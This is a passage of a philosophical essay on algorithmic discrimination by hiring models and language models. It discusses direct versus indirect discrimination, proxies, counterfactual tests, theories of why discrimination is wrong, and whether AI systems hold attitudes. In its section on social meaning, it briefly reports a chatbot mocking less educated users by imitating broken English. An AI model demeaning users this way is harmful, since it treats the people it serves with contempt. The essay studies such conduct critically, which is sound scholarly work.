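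The explanatory reading also counts causes that are too remote. A landlord refuses a tenant out of dislike for the tenant's religion, which the tenant learned from parents who had learned it from theirs. The grandparents' teaching helps explain the refusal, but nobody would say that the landlord discriminated because of it. Similarly, race affects income through employment discrimination and unequal schooling, so race is among the causes whenever a lender's algorithm rejects someone for having a low income. Eidelson objects that on this broad reading, a state would discriminate merely by failing to increase funding for middle schools, because disadvantaged children would lose most.

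One remedy is to count only explanations that pass through the discriminator's representation of the trait. Under this requirement, Jack discriminates and the state that neglects its schools does not. But it also excludes all indirect discrimination. Other philosophers therefore keep the broad reading and use the requirement only to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. For software, both approaches raise the difficult question of whether the representation has to be mental.

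### Thomsen's four hiring algorithms

Some philosophers and lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination by the discriminator's state of mind. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, argues against this with four versions of a program that screens job applicants. Gender correlates with measured job performance, and some other features, perhaps height, predict performance only because they correlate with gender. The versions differ in whether the employer gives the program gender itself or these proxies, and in whether the employer wants to keep women out, but women do worse in all four.

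On a broad mental-state account, discrimination is direct whenever it stems from an objectionable attitude towards the group. On a narrow account, the attitude must also lead the employer to use group membership itself as a criterion. The last column gives the result if only the features matter.

| | Input | Does the employer aim to exclude women? | Broad account | Narrow account | Features only |
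|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm 1** | Gender | Yes | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| **Algorithm 2** | Proxies | Yes | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| **Algorithm 3** | Gender | No | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| **Algorithm 4** | Proxies | No | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

Thomsen defends the last column by pointing out that Algorithms 1 and 3 could be identical. If a well-meaning employer copied the program from a misogynist, it would be strange to say that the program had switched from direct to indirect discrimination. By contrast, Lippert-Rasmussen's *Why ‘Indirect Discrimination’ Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept* defines indirect discrimination partly by the absence of an objectionable mental state. On that definition, Algorithm 3 discriminates indirectly if the disadvantage is disproportionate, which is hard to accept because the algorithm uses gender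 openly.

In another of Thomsen's cases, the Inept Misogynist, an employer who wants to avoid hiring women favours applicants who attended certain schools and have certain hobbies, expecting these to correlate with gender. His ideas about the correlations are badly out of date, so the policy does not disadvantage women. On the broad account, either no discrimination took place or a policy with no effect on women directly discriminates against them. Following Eidelson, Thomsen distinguishes the choice of a policy from the policy itself. The employer discriminated directly in choosing the policy, but the policy was only a failed attempt at indirect discrimination.

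Intent therefore still matters to how we describe the people who build or use a system. The philosopher Andrew Altman points to the literacy tests that kept Black citizens from voting in the American South. The tests never mentioned race, but Altman considers them direct discrimination because the people who wrote and applied them acted on racial grounds. On Thomsen's view, those people discriminated directly in choosing the tests, while the tests themselves discriminated indirectly. This view does not excuse the people who chose the tests, though it may sound too mild about the tests themselves. Similarly, an employer who buys a model because an audit showed that it marks down Black names discriminates directly in buying it. An employer who buys the same model without knowing this does not, even though the model treats applicants the same way.

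Whether discrimination is direct or indirect is also a poor guide to how much it affects outcomes. Thomsen describes a program that discriminates directly by giving gender a weight of 2, but gender will rarely change the result because an unrelated factor has a weight of 100. A second program discriminates indirectly by replacing gender with a correlated feature. That feature has a weight of 5,000, so it almost entirely determines the outcome.

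Thomsen doubts that a program's output by itself always disadvantages someone. If a program uses gender and ethnicity to diagnose a dangerous disease more accurately, and doctors treat the patients it identifies, nobody is worse off. If a murderous regime instead kills women and members of ethnic minorities who receive the diagnosis, the program is the same, so the discrimination seems to lie in what the regime does with it. A hiring model's "no" also doesn't harm applicants until an employer acts on it. But applicants, unlike these patients, compete for the same jobs, so lowering one group's scores will normally hurt its members once an employer relies on the model.

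### Where a language model falls

Thomsen admits that Algorithm 3 is unlikely in practice, because a developer would normally notice gender among the inputs. It is much easier to imagine a developer unknowingly building a language model that uses gender, because nobody chooses a list of features for it. The model receives a CV as text, and training determines which patterns in the text affect the answer.

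If a model infers race from the name on a CV, and this inference lowers the applicant's chances, race has become what Thomsen calls an "effective feature", and by his criterion the discrimination is direct. It appears indirect, with the name as a proxy, if we look only at the input, because the CV contains a name but doesn't state the applicant's race. But Jack also saw only an application, and it would be odd to say that he discriminated on the basis of names rather than race.

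Some evidence suggests that models process hints of race much like explicit statements of it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that naming a loan applicant's university activated the same layers of the model as stating the applicant's race. But each layer does many things at once, so this overlap doesn't prove that the model inferred race and acted on it.

Thomsen assumes that models have no mental states but still classes Algorithm 3 as direct discrimination, even though that program has only a column of ones and zeros for gender. If a column of data is enough, an internal signal for race that plays the same part should be enough too, even if the model inferred the applicant's race instead of reading it from a form. Anyone who objects that a model's inference can't be the relevant kind of representation, because models have no mental states, also has to deny that Algorithm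 3 discriminates directly.

The model may also infer race incorrectly. A white applicant with a distinctively Black name can lose an interview because the model infers that he is Black, just as an employer can discriminate based on a false belief. A Black applicant with a typically white name may avoid this discrimination. Most paired tests use fictional applicants, who have no race, so they measure the response to apparent race.

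A model can also discriminate in both ways at once, if a name lowers a score partly because it suggests race and partly because it is rare.

### Perfect proxies and a third category

Thomsen's criterion is hardest to defend when a proxy is perfect. If the proxies in Algorithm 4 together identified every applicant's gender without error, Algorithm 4 could reject exactly the same people as Algorithm 3. Yet under the criterion, Algorithm 4 would discriminate indirectly and Algorithm 3 directly.

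In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination, for cases like this one. The program doesn't discriminate directly, because no representation of gender guides its decision. But it burdens women and only women, whereas a height rule in the real world just burdens women more often than men. They argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong in this category, along with some cases of implicit bias.

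Names are far from perfect proxies for race. The models in Dasanaike's tests inferred race with at most 86.7% accuracy, even when they also received details such as party registration. Few real systems will fall into the third category if it covers only perfect proxies, but if we include good, imperfect ones, we need some way to distinguish a proxy from an ordinary correlation.

There is no agreed way to define proxy discrimination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that existing definitions variously rely on statistics, causes and intentions. Hellman shows that such definitions classify the same cases differently. On a statistical account by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease is therefore a proxy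 when an insurer's algorithm uses it. Postcodes used by a bank are not, because they predict repayment partly by reflecting wealth and income. On Gabrielle Johnson's historical account, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. This covers the postcodes but probably not the support group. If a proxy requires an intention to select by the trait, neither case qualifies.

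The alumni networks that Karvonen and Marks added to CVs raise the same difficulty. An employer can presumably learn something about an applicant's education from a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, whatever the applicant's race, so the degree is not a proxy on the statistical account. It is a proxy on the historical account, because the exclusion of Black students from other colleges helps to explain who went to Howard. More measurements would not resolve this disagreement. Hellman argues that calling a feature a proxy means that we should treat its use as if it were the use of the trait itself. Which features qualify then depends on why race and sex deserve protection in the first place. The label also has practical consequences, because European Union law generally allows no "objective justification" for direct discrimination, as Weerts and Binns (2024) note in *Unlawful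 Proxy Discrimination*.

### The same applicant, but of another race

The "but for" test assumes that we can change a person's race and keep everything else the same. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a US court decision that frames the central question this way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl cited that decision in support of his causal theory of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the whole model is wrong.

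The philosopher Lily Hu objects that the test is circular. Suppose a male boss fires a woman for rejecting his sexual advances, and we ask whether he would have fired a man. If we imagine a male employee the boss is equally attracted to, the boss would have fired him too, so the woman's sex made no difference. But if we assume the boss is attracted only to women, he would have made no advances to a man, and the woman was fired because of her sex. To choose between these comparisons, we must already know whether being harmed because someone is sexually attracted to you counts as being harmed because of your sex, which is what the test was supposed to tell us.

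Race raises a similar problem. Hu (2024) defends a "thick constructivist" account of race as a social position in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* On this account, certain correlations with being Black are part of what it is to be Black in a given society, so a program that acts on those correlations acts on race. A racial version of Algorithm 4 could therefore discriminate directly, even though it has no input for race and never infers it. We also couldn't change an applicant's race to white while keeping his name, Jamal, and his degree from Howard the same, because both would then mean something different.

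Many people will find this too broad. If colleges and neighbourhoods are part of race, it might seem that people could change their race by moving house. Thick constructivists can answer that no single feature is enough to determine someone's race, and that people have little control over most of the other features.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends causal tests without rejecting Hu's account of race. Its example is a bird trained to peck at red objects. We can't change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, for example from crimson to cyan, but redness can still cause the pecking. Likewise, race can be a cause even if it consists of many smaller features. An auditor who changes a name changes one of those features.

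The comparison works best if different ways of changing race have similar effects. Any change from red to blue will stop the bird from pecking, but replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" may affect a hiring decision differently from replacing Harvard with Howard. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing what to vary is partly a moral decision. They describe an audit in which a man and a woman attend the same interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up. In one sense only their gender differs, but critics would reply that norms of dress are part of gender, so their clothes should have differed too.

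A paired test can still show that a model's answers change with the name, whatever race is. Hu questions the inference from an effect of names to an effect of race. This objection matters most when an audit finds no effect, because a model could ignore names and still mark down graduates of Howard University. Whether that is racial discrimination depends on the auditor's view of race or of proxies. Hellman thinks we can often avoid the metaphysical question. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, it makes no practical difference whether using a wheelchair is part of being disabled or a proxy for it, as long as we treat both alike.

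### Discrimination against advantaged groups

In several recent audits, models favoured Black applicants or women. This can count as discrimination against white applicants or men on the social-salience view, but not on the narrower view that counts only the traits of disadvantaged groups.

People usually think of disadvantaged groups when they talk about race or sex discrimination, which supports the narrower view. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view may cover too much. Low intelligence is associated with poverty, yet few people would say that a university discriminates by selecting for intelligence. The view may also cover too little, since people outside any disadvantaged group can suffer objectionable treatment because of a trait. The social-salience view seems to fit a morally neutral definition better. It allows someone to say that a model discriminates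 against white applicants and still hold that discrimination against Black applicants is worse, or that only the latter is wrong.

The case for treating groups differently is stronger with indirect discrimination. On the prevailing view, a neutral rule discriminates indirectly only if its unequal burden reflects past direct discrimination against the group, so the cause of a disparity matters as much as its direction. If a model represents race and marks white applicants down as a result, it discriminates against them directly on the social-salience view. If it instead rewards rare names, and more of the Black names in the audit are rare, white applicants do worse, but not because of past discrimination against them. On the prevailing view, this disparity is not discrimination. A model that penalised rare names to the same degree could discriminate indirectly against Black applicants if past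 discrimination helped make their names rare in the training text.

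## What could make unintended discrimination wrong?

A hiring model might infer race from names and advance the same CV less often when the name suggests that the applicant is Black. This may well be direct discrimination, even if neither the developer nor the employer wanted it. But discrimination is not wrong by definition, so we still have to ask whether this treatment is wrong, and why. To explain what makes discrimination wrong, philosophers mostly appeal to disrespect, harm, social meaning or unequal standing. They usually use "wrong" to mean only that there is a moral reason against the act, which other reasons can outweigh.

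### Disrespect

In 1992 the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that it is wrong to treat people worse because of a mistaken judgement that they have less moral worth, however small the effects. If an employer discards CVs with Black names because he thinks Black people matter less, he wrongs the applicants even if they soon find better jobs. But when discrimination is unintended, nobody has that belief, unless the model counts as having it, so Alexander's theory gives no reason to call the disparity wrong. Alexander has since given up the theory, as Thomsen (2023) notes in *No Disrespect*.

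Lippert-Rasmussen objects that a false belief about moral worth does not make an act worse. Suppose that animals and humans have equal moral status. One experimenter mistakenly thinks animals matter less and performs painful experiments on them. Another knows that animals are our equals and performs the same experiments anyway. Only the first experimenter acts on a false belief, but the second seems no better, and perhaps worse.

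Eidelson's version of the theory can explain this. For him, disrespect means failing, without good reason, to give people's interests equal weight. It requires no hostility or false belief, so both experimenters show it. The one who knows better also shows contempt, which is why his conduct seems worse. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that contempt doesn't always make things worse. He imagines two people, Red and White, who believe, reasonably but falsely, that Yorks matter less than Lancasters. Both perform painful experiments on people, mainly to conform. Red experiments on Yorks, while White experiments on Lancasters, giving their interests less weight than she thinks they deserve. Only White shows contempt, yet it isn't clear that she acts more wrongly than Red.

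The meaning of "less weight" is also in question. Thomsen describes two employers who always favour group B over group D. One undervalues D's interests, while the other gives them their proper weight but exaggerates B's. Both seem equally disrespectful to D, so Thomsen proposes a relative measure, on which an employer is disrespectful if it discounts one group's interests more than another's. On this measure, marking white applicants up is as disrespectful as marking Black applicants down.

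The measure gives an odd result when applied to the model itself. Unless models have attitudes, which is a separate question, a model that answers "yes" or "no" takes no account of anyone's interest in getting the interview, so it doesn't discount Black applicants' interests more than white applicants'. A height gauge also takes no account of people's interests, and people don't consider it disrespectful.

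### Binns and the people behind the system

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, raises a general challenge. If discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt, animosity or disrespect, and a machine cannot have such states, then a machine cannot wrongfully discriminate. On this view, its decisions may still be objectionable because of the inequality they produce, but we should not call that wrongful discrimination. Binns assumes that machines are not conscious.

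He also considers two replies that a defender of these theories could make. The first is that the people who build a system may have bad intentions, or may negligently overlook a disparity they didn't intend. The second is that the system may have learned from prejudiced human judgements, in which case we might criticise its output as we would criticise the collective judgement of a group. This second reply suits a program trained on one company's past hiring decisions, but it suits a language model less well, because most of the people whose text the model learned from were not judging job applicants.

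Negligence is a more promising explanation. Moreau argues that people who unintentionally cause an unjustified disadvantage can still be disrespectful, because they fail to treat the interests of those affected as equal in importance to their own or other people's. An employer who learns of the name gap but keeps the model because replacing it would be a nuisance is a clear example. An employer who never tests the model is probably another. This second employer can't excuse itself by saying that it is equally careless about all applicants, since Moreau's comparison includes the employer's own interests.

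On this view, however, the same output can be disrespectful at one company and not at another. Suppose two employers buy the same model. One hires a competent auditor, who happens to miss the gap, and the other doesn't bother. Black applicants lose the same number of interviews at both companies, but only the careless employer has disrespected them. Eidelson might not excuse the careful employer so easily, because he thinks respecting people as equals takes more than reasoning in good faith. But the careful employer is mistaken about what the model does, not about how much the applicants matter. A defender of the disrespect theory should probably accept that the careful employer's applicants have suffered a misfortune, or a wrong of some other kind.

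### Do motives affect what we may do?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises a more general doubt about such theories, arguing that motives rarely settle whether an act is permissible. Saving a drowning stranger in the hope of a reward is still permissible, and the motive affects only how much praise the rescuer deserves. Alexander now thinks this argument undermines the disrespect theory altogether. Scanlon, however, makes an exception for discrimination. An employer may be free to dismiss a woman for many reasons, but it is wrong to dismiss her because she is a woman.

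According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak (2025) hold that bad attitudes don't usually make a permissible act wrong, with an exception when people act on them by discriminating against a marginalised group, because such acts contribute to the group's lower standing. This explanation gives no reason to call the name gap wrong if nobody has a bad attitude.

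Thomsen rejects the exception. In one of his cases, Adam is deciding whether to invite Fatima, who is Arab, to join a study group. He gives her interests less weight because she is Arab, but he also enjoys the company of Arab people. These two effects exactly cancel out, so he is as likely to invite her as if she were white, and he does. Adam discounts Fatima's interests just as much as if he had left her out, but there seems to be nothing wrong with inviting her. Thomsen concludes that disrespect reflects badly on the person who shows it without making the act wrong.

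The study-group case is persuasive about the invitation, although someone could insist that Fatima has a complaint about how Adam decided. If Thomsen is right, the absence of an attitude matters less than it seemed, and a disparity that nobody intended could be as wrong as a deliberate one if its effects are as bad.

### Harm

Harm-based theories hold that discrimination is wrong when and because it makes people worse off. They don't require intent, since an applicant loses the interview whether a bigot or a program makes the decision. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and that many small acts of discrimination together keep a group at a disadvantage. On his view, a gap that disadvantages applicants with typically Black names is normally worse than an equal gap that disadvantages applicants with typically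 white names.

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies a harm-based theory to software that disadvantages a group without using group membership as an input. He argues that group differences in approval rates, accuracy or types of error are not bad in themselves, because we could remove them by making one group worse off and nobody better off. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model advances 400 white-named CVs and 340 Black-named ones. The employer could equalise the rates by rejecting 60 of the successful white-named CVs at random. If no one else got those interviews, this "levelling down" would only add to the harm.

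Most employers, however, have a fixed number of interviews to offer, so the name gap shifts interviews from some applicants to others without changing how many people miss out. Thomsen answers that a loss can do more harm to more vulnerable people or groups. If several employers have already turned an applicant down because of his name, he probably has more to lose from another rejection. By the same reasoning, a model that favours Black names, as several newer ones do, might cause less harm than a neutral model, though it would still harm White applicants who lose interviews because of it.

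In *Learning to Discriminate*, which is about tools that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, Davies and Douglas (2020) distinguish outcomes that depend on people's beliefs, such as humiliation, from outcomes that don't, such as a group's over-representation among those the tool classifies as high-risk. Applicants rarely learn why a model rejected them, so a model that treats applicants differently by name may humiliate nobody until an auditor reveals the difference. Davies and Douglas point out that hidden profiling could be less bad in this respect but worse overall, because it also escapes public scrutiny.

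Under a harm-based theory, even perfectly accurate selection can be wrong. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. If Black applicants have had fewer chances to gain skills, employers may treat race as a sign of skill. Black people who expect this have less reason to invest in training, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Segregation adds to the disadvantage, because people whose friends and neighbours also lack good jobs have fewer contacts to help them find one. Stigma then leads others to regard the result as normal, or as the group's own fault.

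An algorithm that chose exactly the applicants who would perform best would tend to continue this pattern. Real algorithms are likely to do so even more, because able people from a disadvantaged group often have less in common with previous top performers and so look like riskier choices. Eidelson objects to what such decisions do to society, and doesn't claim that each rejected applicant is personally wronged. His argument therefore depends on the decisions' consequences. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new borrowers went bankrupt, for example, the change could make racial inequality worse.

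It is hard to blame a single employer for a pattern that would exist without that employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one person's contribution may be too small to make any difference, and that it may be the state's job to correct unjust social patterns. A widely used hiring model is easier to fault, because a small gap between groups that may affect two or three people a year in one manager's decisions can affect thousands when many employers use the same model.

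### Is harmless discrimination wrong?

Some discrimination seems wrong even though it harms nobody. Adam Slavny and Tom Parr imagine Helen, a racist admissions officer at Cambridge who doesn't want to be around dark-skinned students. She uses her connections to make sure qualified dark-skinned applicants are also offered extra places at Oxford, which they prefer and would not otherwise have got into. The students benefit and nobody else loses a place, yet Helen seems to have acted wrongly. Slavny and Parr think her motive explains why.

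Thomsen notes that, on his definition, Helen discriminates in favour of these applicants and not against them, though he treats this as a matter of terminology. He also suggests that her conduct may seem wrong for reasons other than disrespect, since she neglects her professional duties, risks offending the students and shows a bad character. To test whether disrespect matters as well, he changes the story so that Helen has no prejudice, gives everyone's interests equal weight, and does the same thing because of a drunken bet that she can subvert admissions along racial lines without getting caught. Thomsen thinks this is about as bad as the original. Readers may not share his reaction, and the two cases differ in more than disrespect, since the bet adds a new kind of recklessness.

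In the CV example, suppose the model rejects a Black applicant because of his name, he finds a better job the following week, and nobody ever discovers what happened. If the rejection also doesn't worsen racial inequality, it's difficult to say what is wrong with it. Our sense that harmless discrimination is wrong seems to depend largely on imagining someone like Helen, so it is weaker evidence against harm-based theories when a disparity is unintended.

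Anyone who still thinks the rejection was wrong could adopt a rule-based version of the theory, as Richard Arneson suggests. Discrimination usually does harm, so forbidding all of it may work better than letting people judge each case for themselves. This makes good sense for hiring software, since an employer can't know in advance which rejected applicants will find better jobs.

### Social meaning

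Hellman has proposed that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, when it treats them as having lower moral status. Whether an act demeans someone depends on the society's conventions and history, not on what the agent intended or how the person felt. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, recounts Hellman's example of South African prisons under apartheid, which made Black prisoners wear shorts while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were what boys wore, so the rule demeaned the men who had to wear them, even though shorts may have been more comfortable in the heat.

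Reinhardt thinks this theory suits algorithms well. Software has no intentions, people often don't know how it has classified them, and some harmful patterns emerge from combinations of data that no developer foresaw. On this theory, a classification can still be demeaning. In the CV example, employers have a long history of rejecting Black applicants as inferior, and a lower score for a Black name fits that history. A lower score for surnames with three syllables would be just as arbitrary but would not demean anyone.

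Hellman adds that people can demean only those over whom they have power. Employers clearly have power over applicants, but the condition is doubtful in other cases. Moreau objects that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex. Similarly, when Claude 3 Opus mocked less educated users by imitating broken English, the replies seemed demeaning, although a chatbot has no obvious power over its users.

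### Can a machine's output demean?

Those mocking replies were demeaning because of what the words meant. If a hiring model's "no" is demeaning, it must be because of the practice it belongs to, since white and Black applicants receive the same word. Davies and Douglas don't regard predictive tools as agents that can act wrongly, so they ask what people express by using them. They compare this with shopping, where a customer who hands over money and takes some chocolate with the shopkeeper's permission has bought it, whatever she thinks has happened.

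Davies and Douglas argue that machine-learning tools can have a social meaning even though they are new, because racial profiling and risk assessment are both familiar and their meanings would carry over to the new tools. They imagine two towns, Springfield and Shelbyville. The people of Springfield hate everyone from Shelbyville, but nobody in either town knows that all Springfielders are white and all Shelbyvillians Black, or that racism and poverty drove the Black families out of Springfield generations ago. Then one Springfielder finds out, and soon almost everyone in Springfield knows. If Springfielders go on saying that they want nothing to do with Shelbyville, their words now plausibly express racial disrespect, even when the speaker is one of the few who still don't know.

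They draw a similar conclusion about a tool that has learned a perfect proxy for race. Once this is widely known, using the tool could express racial disrespect, at least if nobody tries to reduce its effects and members of an oppressed group reasonably see its use as indifference to past injustice. The case is less clear when the proxy is weak, for example if Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% Black. Distinctively Black names are a much better proxy, though not a perfect one. On this account, an audit can change what an employer expresses by using a model, even if the model's answers stay the same.

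Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters in its own right. Suppose a tourist uses a foreign word without knowing that it's a slur. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist couldn't have been expected to know better, it's hard to see what was wrong with saying it. If it hurts someone, or the tourist was careless, the harm or carelessness explains why it was wrong. A language model seems similar to the tourist, because its output can have an offensive meaning without any offensive thought behind it.

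Some philosophers reply that social meaning is more than convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Shin and Andrea Sangiovanni focus on the attitude that observers can reasonably attribute to someone, given the context. It may not be an attitude that anyone actually has. For example, a company may know that its model marks down Black names and keep using it. Observers can reasonably take the company to be indifferent to Black applicants, even if each of its managers feels bad about this and assumes that a colleague is dealing with it.

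Imputing contempt to the model itself is harder to justify than imputing it to the company. When a human recruiter repeatedly rejects Black applicants, we suspect contempt because people who do this are often prejudiced. The same pattern in a model could come from associations between words in its training text, so the inference is much weaker.

Even then, we need to know why an attitude that nobody holds should wrong the applicant. Sangiovanni answers that everyone has an interest in social recognition, which includes being able to see their identity as something others value. Someone who uses a stigmatised trait against another person damages that interest, which can be a harm even without further consequences. Reinhardt appeals to Kant's idea that we owe every person respect. Both answers make more sense for an employer than for a program, because applicants have a relationship with the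 company that might hire them, and the company, unlike the program, can owe them respect.

### Unequal standing

Moreau thinks discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals. She argues that it can do this in three ways, each enough to make it wrong, and that looking for a single explanation is a mistake. The name gap could involve all three.

Unintended discrimination could be wrong because it contributes to social subordination, in which a group has less power than others, receives less consideration and suffers from negative stereotypes. Institutions can support subordination by treating the circumstances of the dominant group as normal. A model that scored familiar names higher than rare ones might do this without representing race at all.

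The gap could also restrict what Moreau calls deliberative freedom. People should be able to make important choices without constantly having to worry that a trait such as their race will count against them. A Black applicant who has heard about the gap may wonder whether to use his middle name, or whether to leave a Black alumni network off his CV. White applicants rarely face this choice. But if nobody has heard about the gap, it probably won't affect anyone's deliberations.

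Finally, discrimination can deny people a basic good, meaning something they need to be full and equal participants in society and to be seen as such. Work is a plausible example. Being denied one interview doesn't exclude anyone from work, but an applicant could face something close to exclusion if most employers in a field used the same model and it kept rejecting him.

Critics say that these are not separate wrongs. Race may weigh on an applicant's choices only because Black people are subordinate in wider society, and work may count as a basic good because people without it have lower standing. If so, subordination would explain the other wrongs too. Moreau replies that each wrong can occur without the others. The critics may still be right about the name gap, since its effects on deliberation and access to work both seem to depend on wider racial inequality.

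A model that favours Black names treats white applicants worse, but it doesn't subordinate white people as a group. If the other two wrongs in Moreau's theory depend on subordination, the theory gives white applicants little ground for complaint. If they don't, a white applicant could complain that a widely used model had kept him out of work.

### Compounding past injustice

Past injustice may also limit how we can treat its victims now. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that we have a reason not to compound an injustice. We do this when we take an injustice or its immediate effects as our reason for acting, and thereby make the harm worse. In one of her examples, an insurer charges a woman more for life insurance because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die. In another, an employer rejects an applicant because she lacks skills that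 her unjustly underfunded school failed to teach her.

In a third example, employers discriminate against Darnell partly because his name sounds Black, so he earns less than he should. When he applies for a mortgage, the lender ignores his income because it knows that using income would disadvantage Black applicants. It instead uses machine learning to find other predictors, which turn out to be credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged Darnell's credit and his health, and low pay may have made him less likely to marry. The lender still compounds the injustice when it rejects him on these grounds.

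Hellman doesn't think that this reason always outweighs others. It is permissible to leave an abusive partner even if he became abusive because he was abused himself. In hiring, the principle might help only applicants who fall slightly short of their competitors.

A paired test could easily miss this kind of wrong, because it holds constant the qualifications and work history through which past injustice usually affects an applicant. A model could ignore names and still compound injustice by rejecting Aliyah for her lack of skills. Hellman's principle may apply to the name gap, because she thinks we can also compound injustices that make data inaccurate. For example, a model might have learned from the records of prejudiced managers to mark down Black names.

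Eidelson doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test that predicts violence to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because of the lasting effects of child abuse. The state would use the same test even if child abuse didn't exist, so Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Amy's case seems worse because her insurer uses the abuse itself, and thus seems to accept it.

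He also describes a wealthy Black woman who recently moved from Africa to the United States and has suffered little racial injustice. She loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that holds only because of racial injustice in the United States. The decision compounds no earlier injustice against her, but it is just as troubling. The example fits the CV case because a model that marks down Black names does so whatever the applicant's history.

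In her reply, which Eidelson quotes, Hellman maintains that compounding injustice is wrong even when it expresses nothing, and suggests that her intuitions and Eidelson's may differ. Aliyah's case is a good test of these intuitions. Readers who think the employer has more reason to help her than to help someone equally unskilled through bad luck will side with Hellman, although she leaves open whether compounding misfortune is also wrong.

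Her principle is also difficult to apply to a language model because it applies only when someone takes an injustice or its effects as a reason, and the employer may not know which features of a CV affected the answer. Hellman says that an actor needs only good evidence, not certainty, that injustice lies behind a correlation. But an employer who doesn't know which correlations the model relies on can't have that evidence.

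### Unequal respect without an attitude

The name gap can still be wrong because of the harm it does, including its contribution to racial inequality, even if neither the system nor anyone responsible for it has a relevant attitude. This harm is different from unequal respect. Compounding an injustice doesn't require a hostile attitude either, but someone must act on the injustice or its effects, which they can do without being disrespectful.

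Alexander's theory finds unequal respect only where someone believes that Black applicants have less moral worth. Eidelson's account of disrespect requires someone to fail to give the applicants' interests their due weight, even without that belief or any hostility. If the model has no attitudes, the one who fails to do so must be a person or an organisation, such as a developer who neglected to test the model or an employer who kept it after learning of the gap.

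Hellman's account of demeaning treatment and Moreau's account of subordination both allow for unequal respect even if the AI system has no attitude toward anyone. Hellman's account depends on the public meaning of disadvantaging people with Black names, and Moreau's depends on how the practice affects their standing in society. Both theories fit best when applied to the employer's use of the model rather than to the model alone.

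## When is it justified to say an AI system has an attitude?

Some theories of wrongful discrimination apply only when someone has a certain attitude. Alexander's theory requires a belief that Black people have less moral worth, and Dinur's account of unintentional discrimination requires a mental state that influences what the discriminator does. A hiring model can discriminate in these ways only if it can have such mental states.

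If a hiring model marks down Black names, someone might say that it thinks Black applicants are less competent, that it wants white applicants to get the job, or that it despises Black people. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly points out that a system might believe that members of some group often fail to get loans, or it might have that outcome as a goal.

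Chalmers argues that finding a concept inside a model tells us little. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we know the whole proposition, we still need to know whether the model treats it as true, aims to make it true, or supposes it for the sake of argument. Karvonen and Marks's "race direction" is therefore evidence that models have something like a concept of race, but it doesn't show what the models take to be true of Black applicants, if anything.

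### Predicting behaviour

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act in whatever way would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way really has beliefs. Donald Davidson held a similar view, and philosophers call both men interpretationists.

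We can also predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be at 70 degrees and believes it is at 60. To avoid crediting thermostats with beliefs, Dennett added the condition that attributing mental states to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism still attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

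Given Dennett's condition, the name gap alone is poor evidence of a belief. "Black names lower the chance of a yes" predicts the gap as well as "the model thinks Black applicants are less competent", and it is simpler. The belief would be worth attributing if it also predicted other behaviour. A recruiter who thought Black applicants less competent would probably also offer them lower salaries, check their references more carefully and doubt their accounts of their achievements, but might stop paying attention to race once a skills test had measured their competence. If a model did all this, the belief would explain several results at once. If the gap appeared only in interview decisions, the belief would predict behaviour that doesn't occur.

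Existing audits give some reason for caution about attributing attitudes to AI systems. DeepSeek models favoured women in interview decisions in Gao and colleagues' audit, but favoured male names in salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' audit. If the same version did both, neither "it thinks women are less capable" nor "it prefers women" would predict both results.

### A stable profile of responses

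According to dispositional theories, to believe something is to have a pattern of tendencies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends such a theory in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, comparing beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever brain processes produce those tendencies. Likewise, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them and think less of a friend who buys a pair. An alien with a completely different brain would share the belief if it had the same tendencies.

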